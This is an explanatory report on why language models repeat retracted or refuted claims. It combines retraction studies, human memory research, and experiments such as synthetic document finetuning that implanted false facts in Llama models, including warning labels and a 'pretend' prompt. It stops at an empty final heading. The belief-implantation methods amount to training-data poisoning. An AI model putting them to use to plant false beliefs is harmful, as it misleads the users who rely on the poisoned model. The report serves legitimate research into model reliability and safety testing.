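# What language models learn from refuted claims and failed attempts when the verdict is lost in training

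## How a text can lose the verdict that it is wrong

A good deal of the text that large language models learn from concerns things that turned out to be wrong. Fact-checkers quote rumours to debunk them, journals keep retracted papers online under a notice, and maths forums are full of failed solutions that are corrected in later replies. A human reader normally takes in such material together with the judgement on it, but a model may learn the material without the judgement and later repeat a refuted claim as if nobody had objected.

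For example, in 2008 two palaeontologists, Per Christiansen and Ji Mazák, described a skull from Gansu Province in China as a new species, *Acinonyx kurteni*, more primitive than any cheetah then known. Live Science's *Ancient Fossil Suggests Origin of Cheetahs* reported the find the same week and quoted an outside expert calling it "extremely exciting stuff". Deng Tao, who had worked for years on fossil mammals from the same basin, thought the skull was a fake and said so in *Acinonyx kurteni based on a fossil composite* (Deng, 2011). In 2012 Mazák conceded that the skull was a composite and retracted the paper.

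Twelve years later, in September 2024, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, whether *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah (*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, 2025). The model answered yes, although its training text ran to October 2023, eleven years after the retraction. Of the 61 claims from retracted papers that the team tested, only three came from papers retracted after that cutoff.

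OpenAI does not publish the model's training text, so nobody outside the company can say exactly what went wrong. The Live Science story shows one way it could have happened. A copy from July 2026 still presents the find as genuine, with no correction. One specialist in the story doubts that the evidence justifies naming a new species, but nobody in it questions whether the skull is genuine. If that page were the only text about the fossil in a model's training data, the data would contain no sign that the find was not genuine.

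The *content* of a text is the claim, solution or behaviour it presents, apart from any judgement on it. A *verdict* is any statement or mark indicating that the content is false, failed, retracted or undesirable. In the cheetah case, the content is the claim about the earliest species, and the retraction notice and Deng's article are verdicts.

The third term, *internalise*, comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's informal sense, a model internalises a text when it treats the content as true while answering related questions. A model that has internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" will direct a tourist who wants to see the tower to Rome. This report uses the term only for answers that the model gives without the text in its context. A model that can quote the cheetah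 claim and then add that the skull was a fake has learned the content without internalising it.

### Reading a text and learning from it

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the sequence and on the model's *weights*, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. In *pretraining*, a program goes through a huge body of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The adjustments are meant to reduce the *training loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts each next token. *Finetuning* is further training on a smaller set of texts, such as sample conversations.

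A text can affect a model's answer in two ways. It can be *in context*, which means it is in the prompt when the model answers. The model can then look back at every word, its weights don't change, and the effect ends with the conversation. If the text is in the training data instead, it shifts the weights slightly. Afterwards the model has only that shift, mixed with the shifts from everything else it trained on, and a later question has to bring the information out again.

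A model can apparently train on a sentence many times without becoming able to act on it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin, which answers in German. They then asked the model to reply as Pangolin, without mentioning German in the prompt. The task would be trivial with the description in context, but after finetuning on a single wording of each description, accuracy was close to zero. It rose only when the training set contained many paraphrases of each description, up to 300.

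This may matter for verdicts because press releases, news stories and lectures retell a striking finding in many different wordings, while its retraction often exists as one formulaic notice. If paraphrase helps in pretraining the way it helped with the chatbots, models should learn the finding more easily than its retraction. This is an extrapolation from a small finetuning experiment, though, and retractions are sometimes retold too, especially when there was a scandal.

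The weights also hold on to content more firmly than a prompt does. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, false facts such as that cakes bake best at 450°F. In one condition a persuasive prompt stated the fact. In the other they used *synthetic document finetuning*: the model trained on 40,000 machine-written documents that all treated the fact as true, alongside an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both methods got the model to use the false fact in practical tasks, such as writing code for an oven. Then the researchers told the model to question its beliefs, and set a second model to argue with it over four turns. The prompted model often gave the fact up. The finetuned model mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to win its opponent over. (Facts that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law,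 were more fragile.)

Models also recognise a verdict far more often when it is on the page than when they must recall it from training. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, and they missed the retraction in 82 to 88 per cent of cases. The comparison set, meant to contain only sound articles, accidentally included three retracted ones whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text of these, the models reported the retraction in eight of nine cases.

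### Three points of loss

A verdict can drop out at three points between the person who wrote it and the model's answer.

The verdict can be *lost before training*, so that the model trains on the content as an ordinary assertion. A false news story may never have been corrected, or the training set may contain a copy of a paper from before its retraction. In other cases, the web page includes the verdict in a banner or in the comments, but the program that extracts the main text removes it.

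The verdict can be *lost in training* when the model processes it along with the content but internalises the content anyway. A small experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that this can happen. They finetuned a model on short definitions that linked made-up names to famous people, using "is" and "is not" as markers. On direct questions about whom a name stood for, the model had internalised the "is" definitions better. They found no such advantage on questions about the person's attributes, such as country, so the negation affected only some of the answers. The definitions were terse and artificial, and the result takes up a single footnote, so it is at most a hint about how models learn from a proper debunking article.

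The verdict can also be *lost at recall*, when the model has learned it and some prompt would bring it out, but the question asked does not. People usually ask about an article's subject, such as cheetahs, and seldom about whether the article was retracted. Thelwall and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation for GPT-4o mini. They think its training data probably included the retraction notices, since these are on the public web, and suggest that the model may fail to connect a notice with the article.

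The later study offers some support for that idea. When the three models wrongly called an article sound, their explanations often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the prompt, which suggests that they had relied only on the prompt. The models also tended to identify the same retracted articles. All three correctly labelled 14 of the 161 as retracted, whereas independent guessing at the same rates would have produced an overlap of about 0.5, so they had retained something about those 14. For the rest, Thelwall leaves open whether training failed to preserve the verdict or the models stored it but could not retrieve it from a title and abstract.

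In principle, one can tell whether a verdict was lost before training, during training or at recall. If the verdict isn't in the training text, it was lost before training. If it is there, the next step is to ask the model directly whether the paper was retracted. A model that answers correctly but still affirms the finding when asked only about the finding has lost the verdict at recall. If no question brings out the verdict, it was more likely lost during training, though an untried prompt might still bring it out. For most commercial models, outsiders can't make the first check because they don't have access to the training text.

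### What the training loss rewards

Loss in training is the least intuitive of the three, because we would expect a model that predicts text well to use a plain statement that the next sentence is false. Part of the explanation is that a model can use the statement and still end up with the wrong belief, and a little algebra shows why.

Take a document in which a verdict v comes first and the content c follows: "The following claim is false: *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah." The model predicts from left to right, so the probability it gives to the whole document is the probability of the verdict, times the probability of the content once the verdict stands in front of it:

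p(v, c) = p(v) × p(c | v)

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

L(v, c) = −log p(v) − log p(c | v)

The loss on a labelled document is therefore the loss on the verdict plus the loss on the content given the verdict. Suppose that before training the model gives this verdict a probability of one in a hundred and the content after it one in a million, and that training raises these to one in ten and one in two. In natural logarithms, the loss falls from 4.6 + 13.8 = 18.4 to 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0. The content accounts for 13.1 of the 15.4 drop. These numbers are invented, but the proportion is probably not misleading, since verdicts tend to be short and formulaic while content is long and specific. Most of the drop in loss on such a document therefore comes from the model getting better at producing the false claim.

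Both terms, moreover, concern text in which the verdict is present. Now someone asks a question q about early cheetahs, and the model has to answer without the document. What counts then is p(a | q), the probability of an answer a given that question, and this quantity appears nowhere in the loss. Two models could score exactly the same on the document and answer differently. One has learned that the cheetah sentence is the sort of thing that follows the words "the following claim is false", and denies it elsewhere. The other has learned that *Acinonyx kurteni* goes with "earliest known cheetah", full stop. What the model does when the verdict is absent is a matter of generalisation, of how a change in the weights that training made for one context carries over to others. (Other documents may of course push directly on p(a | q), for instance a quiz that lists the skull among famous fakes.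 The split describes one document at a time.)

The main experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues shows the same gap in practice. Each definition began with one of two random strings. In the first round of finetuning, one string always marked correct definitions and the other always marked incorrect ones. In the second round, the model trained on new definitions with each string. It internalised definitions more when they began with the string that had marked correct ones. The training losses on the two groups were essentially identical, so the losses alone would not have revealed this difference.

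Slocum and colleagues' finetuning recipe contains a still more direct case, although it had a different purpose. They put a short neutral tag in front of every synthetic document and used *loss masking* on it, which means that the model could see the tag but its prediction of the tag did not count towards the loss. In the notation above, this removes the first term and leaves only −log p(c | tag). The model therefore saw the tag throughout its training on the false fact, yet it still asserted the fact in ordinary conversations that had no tag. The tag may have had some effect, since a model trained with neither the tag nor ordinary web pages in the mix brought up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions. A neutral tag is much weaker than the word "false", and experiments with disclaimers test whether a real verdict does better.

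The order of the two parts matters as well. When the verdict comes after the content, the same rule gives

L(c, v) = −log p(c) − log p(v | c)

and the content term no longer has a verdict in it. Up to the point where the rebuttal begins, the model trains on the claim just as it would on a page that endorses it. Plenty of real refutations have this form: the article quotes the rumour and then takes it apart, or the student's proof runs for a page before someone finds the mistake. If the retraction notice is a separate document altogether, even the second term goes, and the connection between notice and paper has to come from whatever the two texts have in common, such as a title. A verdict at the front at least gives the model the opportunity to tie the content to it. Nothing in the loss on that document forces it to.

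### Unrefuted falsehoods and misread negations

Two other problems produce similar wrong answers and are easy to confuse with this one.

In the first case, the claim is false but no text the model trained on refutes it. Slocum and colleagues included false facts of this sort, for instance that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, after the model's training data ended. Such claims were very easy to implant. In a smaller Llama model, the researchers trained classifiers on the internal activations to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, and the classifiers missed every false fact of this sort. More careful handling of verdicts would not help here, because there is no verdict to lose until somebody discovers the error.

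Whether a text has lost its verdict can change with time, however. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, collected 141 claims from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024. The papers all came from a 2024 text collection that developers used to train the open OLMo models, so those copies could not have carried a retraction notice. An OLMo 3 model gave the retracted papers' answer to 85 to 88 per cent of the test questions. The team had also used that model to validate the questions, so the result shows that such claims survive training but is weak evidence of how many do. The claims were unrefuted when the collection was made, but they now have verdicts, which will be missing from the training text of any new model that uses the old copies.

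A misread negation can also look like a lost verdict. In this case the verdict is in the prompt, but the model still gets it wrong. In the ninth case of Thelwall's accidental test, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 answered that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, although the article's title began with the word "RETRACTED". Anyone who has the prompt can spot this kind of reading error without knowing what the model trained on. Nine cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but if a model reads the notice correctly most of the time and misses more than four in five retractions from memory, its main problem is presumably not reading.

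## What research on human memory says about forgotten sources

People can also remember a claim but forget that it was rejected. Someone sees a tabloid headline saying that shark cartilage helps with arthritis, dismisses it, and a month later has a vague idea that shark cartilage is good for the joints. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake since the 1940s, and they can control what a person reads and when. Their experiments suggest some ways a model might come to repeat a refuted claim. But a model doesn't remember its training the way a person remembers reading an article, so parts of the comparison fail.

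### Working out where a memory came from

*Source monitoring* is the process of judging where a remembered item came from, for instance whether one saw an event or only heard about it. In the standard account, from Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's *Source Monitoring* (1993), people infer the source of a memory, which usually has no label giving its origin. Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry of the same title that a memory brings back features of the original experience, such as colours, places and passing thoughts. People then judge the source by comparing these features with what they expect from different kinds of experience. If a memory has a lot of visual detail, they tend to conclude that they saw the thing happen.

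Most of these judgements are quick and unreflective. When a mistake would have serious consequences, people may check more carefully. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a person vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that night.

People usually identify the source of a memory correctly, but they sometimes get it wrong because memories from different sources share many features. The 1993 paper covers several such errors. In *misattributed familiarity*, people are wrong about why something seems familiar, and may believe a claim just because they have met it before. In *cryptomnesia*, they mistake someone else's idea for their own. They also absorb details from fiction as if they were facts. These errors are more common when people were distracted as the memory formed, when the possible sources are similar, or when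 they have to judge quickly.

### Distrust that wears off

Carl Hovland and his colleagues found one of the first such effects in American soldiers during the Second World War. An army propaganda film had shifted the soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers called this the *sleeper effect* and suspected that the soldiers had at first discounted the film because they distrusted its makers, and had later remembered the message but not who sent it.

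Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested this idea on history students at Yale. Each student read four articles on current controversies, with the supposed source named at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students read that it came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that the same text came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Right after reading, opinions had moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0 per cent of cases when the source was trustworthy and 6.6 per cent when it was not. Four weeks later the first figure had dropped by 10.7 points and the second had risen by 7.4, which left them about level. (Attendance was optional, and only 61 students came to all three sessions.)

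The students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source. They got 84 per cent of the quiz questions right for the trustworthy sources and 82 per cent for the untrustworthy ones, and four weeks later there was still no real difference. Distrust had only stopped them from accepting what they learned. After four weeks, students who had not shared an untrustworthy source's opinion beforehand could still name the source in 55 per cent of cases. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people need not forget the source, so long as the content comes to mind without it. The verdict would then be lost at recall, because a question about submarines doesn't bring it to mind, even though a direct question about the author would.

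The sleeper effect had a poor reputation for decades, and in 1973 two reviewers concluded that it was too unreliable to be worth studying further. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets, and its results partly explain why the effect seemed unreliable. It measured changes in standard deviations (*d*), where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. People who had a reason to distrust a message agreed with it slightly more as time passed (*d* = 0.08), but the views of people who had received no message shifted by the same amount. On average, the effect was therefore only relative, because messages from trusted sources became less persuasive (*d* = −0.21) while distrusted messages did not. The typical study had 27 people in the relevant group, too few to detect even an effect of 0.2.

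Kumkale and Albarracín found that agreement rose by about 0.25, well above the drift in the comparison groups, when the reason for doubt came after the message and readers were able and motivated to think about what they read. They found no increase when the reason for doubt came first.

They also found a larger increase after disclaimers (0.22), which state a verdict outright, than after dubious sources (0.02), which only hint at one. This difference may be due to timing and chance rather than to how explicit the verdict was. Every disclaimer came after the message, whereas most of the dubious sources came before it. When the dubious source was named after the message, the increase was 0.09, and the remaining gap could be chance.

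If people have only stopped connecting the content with its source, reminding them of the source should restore their doubt. A 1953 experiment in the collection tested this by reminding one group of the dubious source just before the final test. Agreement fell by 0.21 in that group and rose by 0.11 in the group without a reminder. Both changes were small enough to be noise, but across 11 other data sets, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people could recall the reason for doubt.

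### Corrections and repetition

People can remember that a claim was refuted and still rely on it. In a well-known experiment published by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert in 1994, people read a series of bulletins about a warehouse fire. An early bulletin mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked questions such as why there had been so much smoke, many people still mentioned the paint, even though they could repeat the correction. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. It is weaker when readers get another explanation, such as arson, to replace the false one. Specific warnings about the effect also reduce it but don't eliminate it. Later meta-analyses find that corrections help but usually leave some influence, though their estimates of how much vary considerably.

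A claim can also gain credibility just by being repeated. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues had college students rate the truth of 60 statements in sessions two weeks apart. Some of the statements were repeated across sessions, and the students rated these as more likely to be true, whether they were true or false. This *illusory truth effect* has replicated much more reliably than the sleeper effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) lists replications from 1979 onwards, including some with fake news and with claims that contradicted what people already knew. The usual explanation is *fluency*. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

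Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, measured the effect in 1,000 British adults. Participants first rated statements for qualities such as interest or importance, and later rated some of the same statements for truth. For a middling statement, the earlier encounter raised the truth rating by 0.26 points on a six-point scale. The rating did not rise when people had rated the statement's truth the first time. Asking whether a claim is true may protect a reader from the effect of its later familiarity, or people may have just stuck to their first answer, since the whole survey took about ten minutes.

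Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016) advise writers to concentrate on making the truth easy to take in, because a correction that repeats a false claim, or illustrates it with anecdotes and pictures, increases the claim's fluency and makes it easier to accept later. This is plausible, but a small test in Kumkale and Albarracín's collection had mixed results. In a 1978 experiment, a disclaimer that restated the message's conclusion before calling it wrong led to a larger sleeper effect (0.23) than one that called it wrong without restating it (0.05). When the researchers added a statement designed to provoke readers into resisting the message, the effect was smaller with the restatement (0.39) than without it (0.44).

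Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, combined repetition with an explicit verdict. They showed 36 health claims, such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", to each of 32 adults aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86. Each claim stayed on the screen for five seconds, followed by the word "true" or "false" for a second and a half. Half of the claims appeared once and half three times, always with the same label. Half an hour or three days later, the participants judged whether each claim was true, false or new. For ethical reasons, the researchers used only claims that health authorities considered true. They assigned the labels arbitrarily and explained this to the participants afterwards.

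After half an hour, repeating the warning helped the older adults. They misremembered 28 per cent of the false claims as true if they had seen them once, and 17 per cent if they had seen them three times. After three days the effect had reversed, and the more often they had read that a claim was false, the more likely they were to call it true. Skurnik and colleagues think repetition strengthened both the memory of the label and the familiarity of the claim, and that the memory of the label then faded faster.

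They count this against a rival theory that people first accept every claim as true and then have to attach a "false" tag to it. On that theory, three warnings give people more chances to attach the tag than one, so repetition should help at both delays. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. If people lost most of their tags within three days, they would still recognise the repeated claims more often, and would call them true by default instead of marking them as new.

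The evidence for the reversal also comes from only about 16 older adults at each delay. Later studies of ordinary debunking messages have mostly not found such backfires. People can apparently come to remember a warning as an endorsement, but there is little reason to think this happens with most warnings.

### What might correspond in a model

The counterpart of an encoded source is any information in a training document about its origin or standing, such as the journal's name or the word "retracted". A model may learn to connect the content with these details. It might also do something like source monitoring without any label. If claims in a breathless style usually turn out to be wrong, a model could learn to associate that style with false claims, much as a person might think "that sounds like something from a tabloid".

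The nearest equivalent of familiarity in a language model is probably the probability it assigns to a statement. Training on text that quotes a claim tends to raise this probability, even when the text debunks the claim. People can resist familiarity if they realise that a claim seems familiar only because of, say, a silly headline. A model may have no separate signal to resist, since the same probability also leads it to produce the sentence. This account is too simple for direct questions, because a model that can recite a claim may still deny it.

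The comparison with human memory starts to fail with decay, because a person's memory of a warning fades over days, but a released model's weights don't change unless someone trains it further. A model that denies the cheetah claim today should deny it just as often next year. Something like a sleeper effect could happen only during training. A model might train on a document marked as false and reject its claim, then train on a lot of unrelated text and come to accept the claim. To check for this, researchers could save copies of the model at intervals during training and ask each copy the same questions. The human results don't guarantee that a model would lose the verdict before the content.

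The order of content and verdict may matter for both people and models, but for different reasons. One explanation of the human results is that the message and the warning act like two opposed messages, and the more recent one fades faster. In a model, left-to-right prediction alone could make the order matter. So if models also did better with the verdict first, this wouldn't show that they forget the way people do.

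The biggest difference from human memory is that a model's weights keep no record of the occasion when each document was read. According to Johnson and Mitchell, the brain binds the features of an event into a single memory, with the hippocampus playing a central part, and people later use these features to judge the source. A person who doubts a memory can try to think back to the page where they read it. A model can name a source only if other text connected the claim with that source, or if it makes up a plausible one.

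For this reason, the term "source amnesia" is a bit misleading for models. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, propose it for models that produce information but cannot give its source. They asked Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter. When they asked for a citation, the model invented a paper. But any biology textbook describes detritivores, so there was probably no single source for the model to have forgotten. The example shows that the model will make up a reference on request, but not that it ever had the right one and lost it.

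The careful kind of checking may survive better. A person can reject the memory of Frank at the party just by knowing that he was away. Similarly, a model that has learned, as a fact about the fossil, that the cheetah skull was a composite could reject the claim without any memory of reading the retraction. A verdict may therefore be more likely to survive if texts present it as part of the subject than if it exists only as a notice on the original paper. This is a guess from the theory of human memory, and it would still leave the problem of continued influence, where people have the correcting fact available and don't use it.

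### Memory tests on language models

Several groups have run versions of these experiments on language models, but they put the material in prompts and conversations instead of training the models on it. Griffin and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same rating tasks as their human participants. GPT-3 retained nothing between prompts, so the second prompt listed its earlier ratings before asking for new ones. The earlier exposure raised GPT-3's truth ratings by 0.54 points, about twice the increase in people. Some of its initial ratings were strange, such as the top truth score it gave to "Spiders have exactly six legs". As with people, earlier exposure did not raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment, and it did not raise truth ratings when the first rating had also been about truth. That last result may mean little for GPT-3, which could copy the earlier rating from the prompt.

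They also considered finetuning GPT-3 on the statements and then asking about them, but decided against it because it seemed more like testing facts learned at school than like the usual illusory truth experiment. The rejected version would have been more useful for studying what models learn from refuted claims.

Even when a statement is repeated within a prompt, the effect depends on the model. Bouleimen and colleagues had four small models play a social media user who scrolls through five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed. The models then rated it, along with three statements they had not seen, on a seven-point scale. Repetition raised the truth rating by about one point in both Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B. In Qwen it raised ratings of importance even more, so that model seems to have rated familiar statements higher in general. Llama 3.1 8B's truth rating rose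 by only 0.1, and its other ratings fell. GPT-5 nano showed no effect on truth ratings. The other posts in the feed accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statement itself.

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested memory for sources more directly. They gave six open models pairs of words in which either the user supplied both words or the model came up with the second. The model then had to say where the second word had come from. When the question was part of the same short exchange, all six models recognised their own words every time. When the questions came only after a whole block of pairs, the models correctly identified the source of 48 per cent of their own words and 66 per cent of the user's, where guessing would give 50.

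Much of this apparent forgetting seems to be a bias towards answering "the user". Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 38 per cent of their own words and 76 per cent of the user's, an average of 57 per cent. When the researchers told them after each answer whether it was correct, both figures came to about 57 per cent, so feedback removed the bias without making the models better overall at telling the two sources apart. Results varied widely between models, and one of the smaller ones began to give systematically reversed answers under feedback. People doing similar tasks also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw. But the models' delay consisted of more text rather than elapsed time, and the earlier turns were still in the conversation, where a person could have scrolled up and checked them.

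All three studies therefore measure how models respond to text in their prompts. The results may not carry over to training, since Slocum and colleagues found that finetuning implanted a false fact more firmly than prompting did. A model that is unaffected by repetition in a news feed could still have internalised a claim that appeared on thousands of pages in its training data. Researchers can find out whether a verdict on those pages would have helped only by training models on text that includes one, as experiments with disclaimers do.

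## Experiments that train models on documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues ran such an experiment as a side test in a project that mainly aimed to make models believe false things. Safety researchers sometimes want to do this, for instance to see how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, or to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible errors. The team worried that a more capable model might notice that its training documents were false and disregard them. So they trained models on documents that each opened with a warning that the content was false. The warnings made little difference to whether the models believed the claims, except when the claims were among the most absurd.

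### Implanting a claim

Synthetic document finetuning begins with a few paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. One claim the team used was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The paragraphs for this claim describe a discoverer called Elena Marconi, brain scans at Stanford and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23 per cent, all of them invented. A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news stories and textbooks. It proposes specific documents of each type, writes them and revises each one once.

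The 40,000 documents are about 500 tokens each, so they add up to about 20 million tokens in support of a single claim. Models usually came to treat a claim as true after training on only 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though absurd claims benefited from more. A model trained on less varied documents, which paraphrased the original description, answered direct questions just as well but applied the claim less often to problems indirectly related to it.

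The team chose 24 claims and sorted them by how badly they clash with what Llama 3.3 70B had already learned.

| Class | Claims | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Some honeybees break the sound barrier when defending the hive | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane and uses it to seal its own cracks | Sounds plausible, but contradicts the science |
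| Before cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Contradicts news reports from the time |
| After cutoff | 5 | A rising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 | None, as the training data ended earlier |

The classes are rough. A wrong oven temperature counts as egregious and methane-absorbing concrete as subtle, which some readers would reverse. The probability that the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before any finetuning was a better predictor, accounting for nearly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of the tests.

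### Testing for belief

A model may repeat a claim when asked about it but not use it elsewhere. The first group of tests therefore checked for *generality*, which means using the claim when the question doesn't mention it. For example, Slocum and colleagues asked the cake model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run and so how fast they wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The team discarded unclear answers, so the scores are shares of the clear ones. The finetuned models used most of the implanted claims in all these tasks. They also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every synthetic document was in English.

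Synthetic documents don't always have such broad effects. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not its behaviour in practical tasks. Attitudes may spread less readily than specific facts like an oven temperature.

The second group tested *robustness*. Besides holding the debates with a second model, the team showed the finetuned models a text containing the implanted claim and asked what was wrong with it. The models usually failed to find the error unless the claim was among the least plausible. Longer reasoning didn't help. Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases, even when the researchers told it to look for contradictions.

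A false belief instilled by training can be general without being robust. The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say whether this model believes the law. *How Can You Tell If You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* suggests that models have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs, and I think the gravity case supports this view. If it is right, "belief" is shorthand for a cluster of test results, and a warning could weaken some of them without affecting others.

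The third group looked at *internal representation* with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false. But they did the same for the less robust models that had only read the claim in a prompt, so passing this test can't mean much by itself. A stricter probe, which had other implanted claims among its training examples, caught most of the false ones. Besides the after-cutoff events, it missed three of the five before-cutoff events. (It may have relied partly on style, since the synthetic documents contain far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.)

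### A warning on every document

For the side test, the team first tried two warnings, both placed before the content. One was a single sentence calling the text a synthetic document "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". The other added a summary of the invented world and pointed out which parts were false.

Belief in the egregious claims fell. For the more plausible classes, Slocum and colleagues report "little to no impact". They give no percentages and later write that such markers do harm belief, so the markers may still have had a small effect on the plausible claims.

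The researchers then tried to make the warning harder to overlook, for example by announcing a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The result was the same. They also turned the documents into chats between a user and an assistant, in case the model was more critical in the format it normally answers in. The warning worked slightly better in the user's message than at the start of the assistant's reply, but again only on the egregious claims.

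When the researchers showed the models the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models pointed to the disclaimer and judged the documents false. The original Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly artificial even without a warning, yet training on them still changed its answers. A model's ability to judge a text when reading it evidently need not affect what it learns from training on that text.

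It is unclear whether the verdict was lost in training or at recall, because the team doesn't describe asking the finetuned models, with no document in context, whether the claim had come from a source marked as false.

A warning works on supersonic bees but fails on a Kansas referendum, I suspect because it is sometimes easier to change the weights so that the claim becomes more probable everywhere than only after the warning. Making the claim more probable everywhere means overriding a great deal of earlier learning in the case of the bees, but hardly any in the case of the referendum. This would fit the finding that the model's initial probabilities predict how well it absorbs a claim.

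It may also be that 40,000 documents are too many for the test to show an effect. The more plausible claims already scored well on the easier tests after 10,000 documents without warnings. If a warning made each document only a quarter as effective, 40,000 documents with warnings would have the same effect as 10,000 without, and the final scores with and without warnings might be almost the same. Repeating the comparison with 2,000 documents would help to distinguish a useless warning from one overwhelmed by the quantity of text. This matters because most refuted claims on the web don't have 40,000 pages devoted to them.

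### Training the model to pretend

One version did prevent belief. The researchers wrote chats that began with a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation. The prompt described the invented world, labelled it as false and included the instruction that the model "must pretend as if these facts are true". The assistant in the chats went along with the claims. When the researchers removed the system prompt at test time, the model no longer showed any belief in the claims.

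The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document than in the chat version, which was the only one that worked for every class of claim. There, it completely stopped the model from believing the egregious claims. For the other claims, it substantially lowered belief on a test in which the model reads the true and false accounts side by side and picks the likelier one, but it did not prevent belief altogether.

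Slocum and colleagues think that the finetuning changed "a roleplay-like portion of the model's cognition" and did not affect the part that answers sincerely. Another of their experiments gives this some support. When they prompted a model to pretend that a claim was true, without any finetuning, it readily gave the false answer but dropped it when told to scrutinise its beliefs. So the model seems to have a way of asserting things that is separate from its ordinary answers. But the team did not measure where in the network the updates went, and without that measurement, their explanation comes close to restating the result.

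A simpler explanation is that the model had less to learn. When a model trains on a token, the push on that token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose the assistant's next words are "450°F" and, to use invented numbers, the model gives them a probability of 0.2. The push is then 0.8. If the system prompt has already told the model to claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the probability might be 0.95 before any training, and the push is only 0.05. Because the instruction already makes the false answer likely, training hardly changes the weights. Inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, seems to work in a similar way.

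The detailed disclaimer is a problem for this account, because it also summarised the claims and so should have made them easier to predict. Perhaps it helped less than an instruction to assert the claims. After a statement that a claim is false, a model may predict that the text will reject the claim, so a document that sincerely asserts it would still be hard to predict. An instruction to assert the claim removes that difficulty, especially in a chat, where models have been trained heavily to follow instructions. An easy first check would be to compare the training losses at the very start of each run. A very low initial loss on the pretending chats would favour the simpler account over the one about roles.

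The important difference seems to be between describing content as false and giving the model a reason to produce it anyway. An ordinary fact-check describes the content as false but rarely gives the model such a reason.

### Sources that look credible

The speaker's identity can also imply a verdict. To test this, the team replaced the invented experts and institutions in the finished documents with famous real ones in one set and believable fictional ones in another, and removed names and affiliations from a third. None of these changes affected the models' belief in the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered it on some tests, but that revision also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

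Other features of the documents mattered much more. The team took poor early drafts, with inconsistent details and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had a model revise them with different aims. Making the drafts agree with one another and state the claim more directly substantially increased belief in the claim, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

This experiment does not show that models ignore credibility, because no version of the documents came from a source with a reputation for getting things wrong. The versions cited a famous university, a plausible invented one or none at all, whereas the 1951 study of Yale students compared Oppenheimer with *Pravda*. The documents also gave the model no chance to learn that some sources are more reliable than others, which implicit meta-learning requires.

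### A tag that makes claims believable

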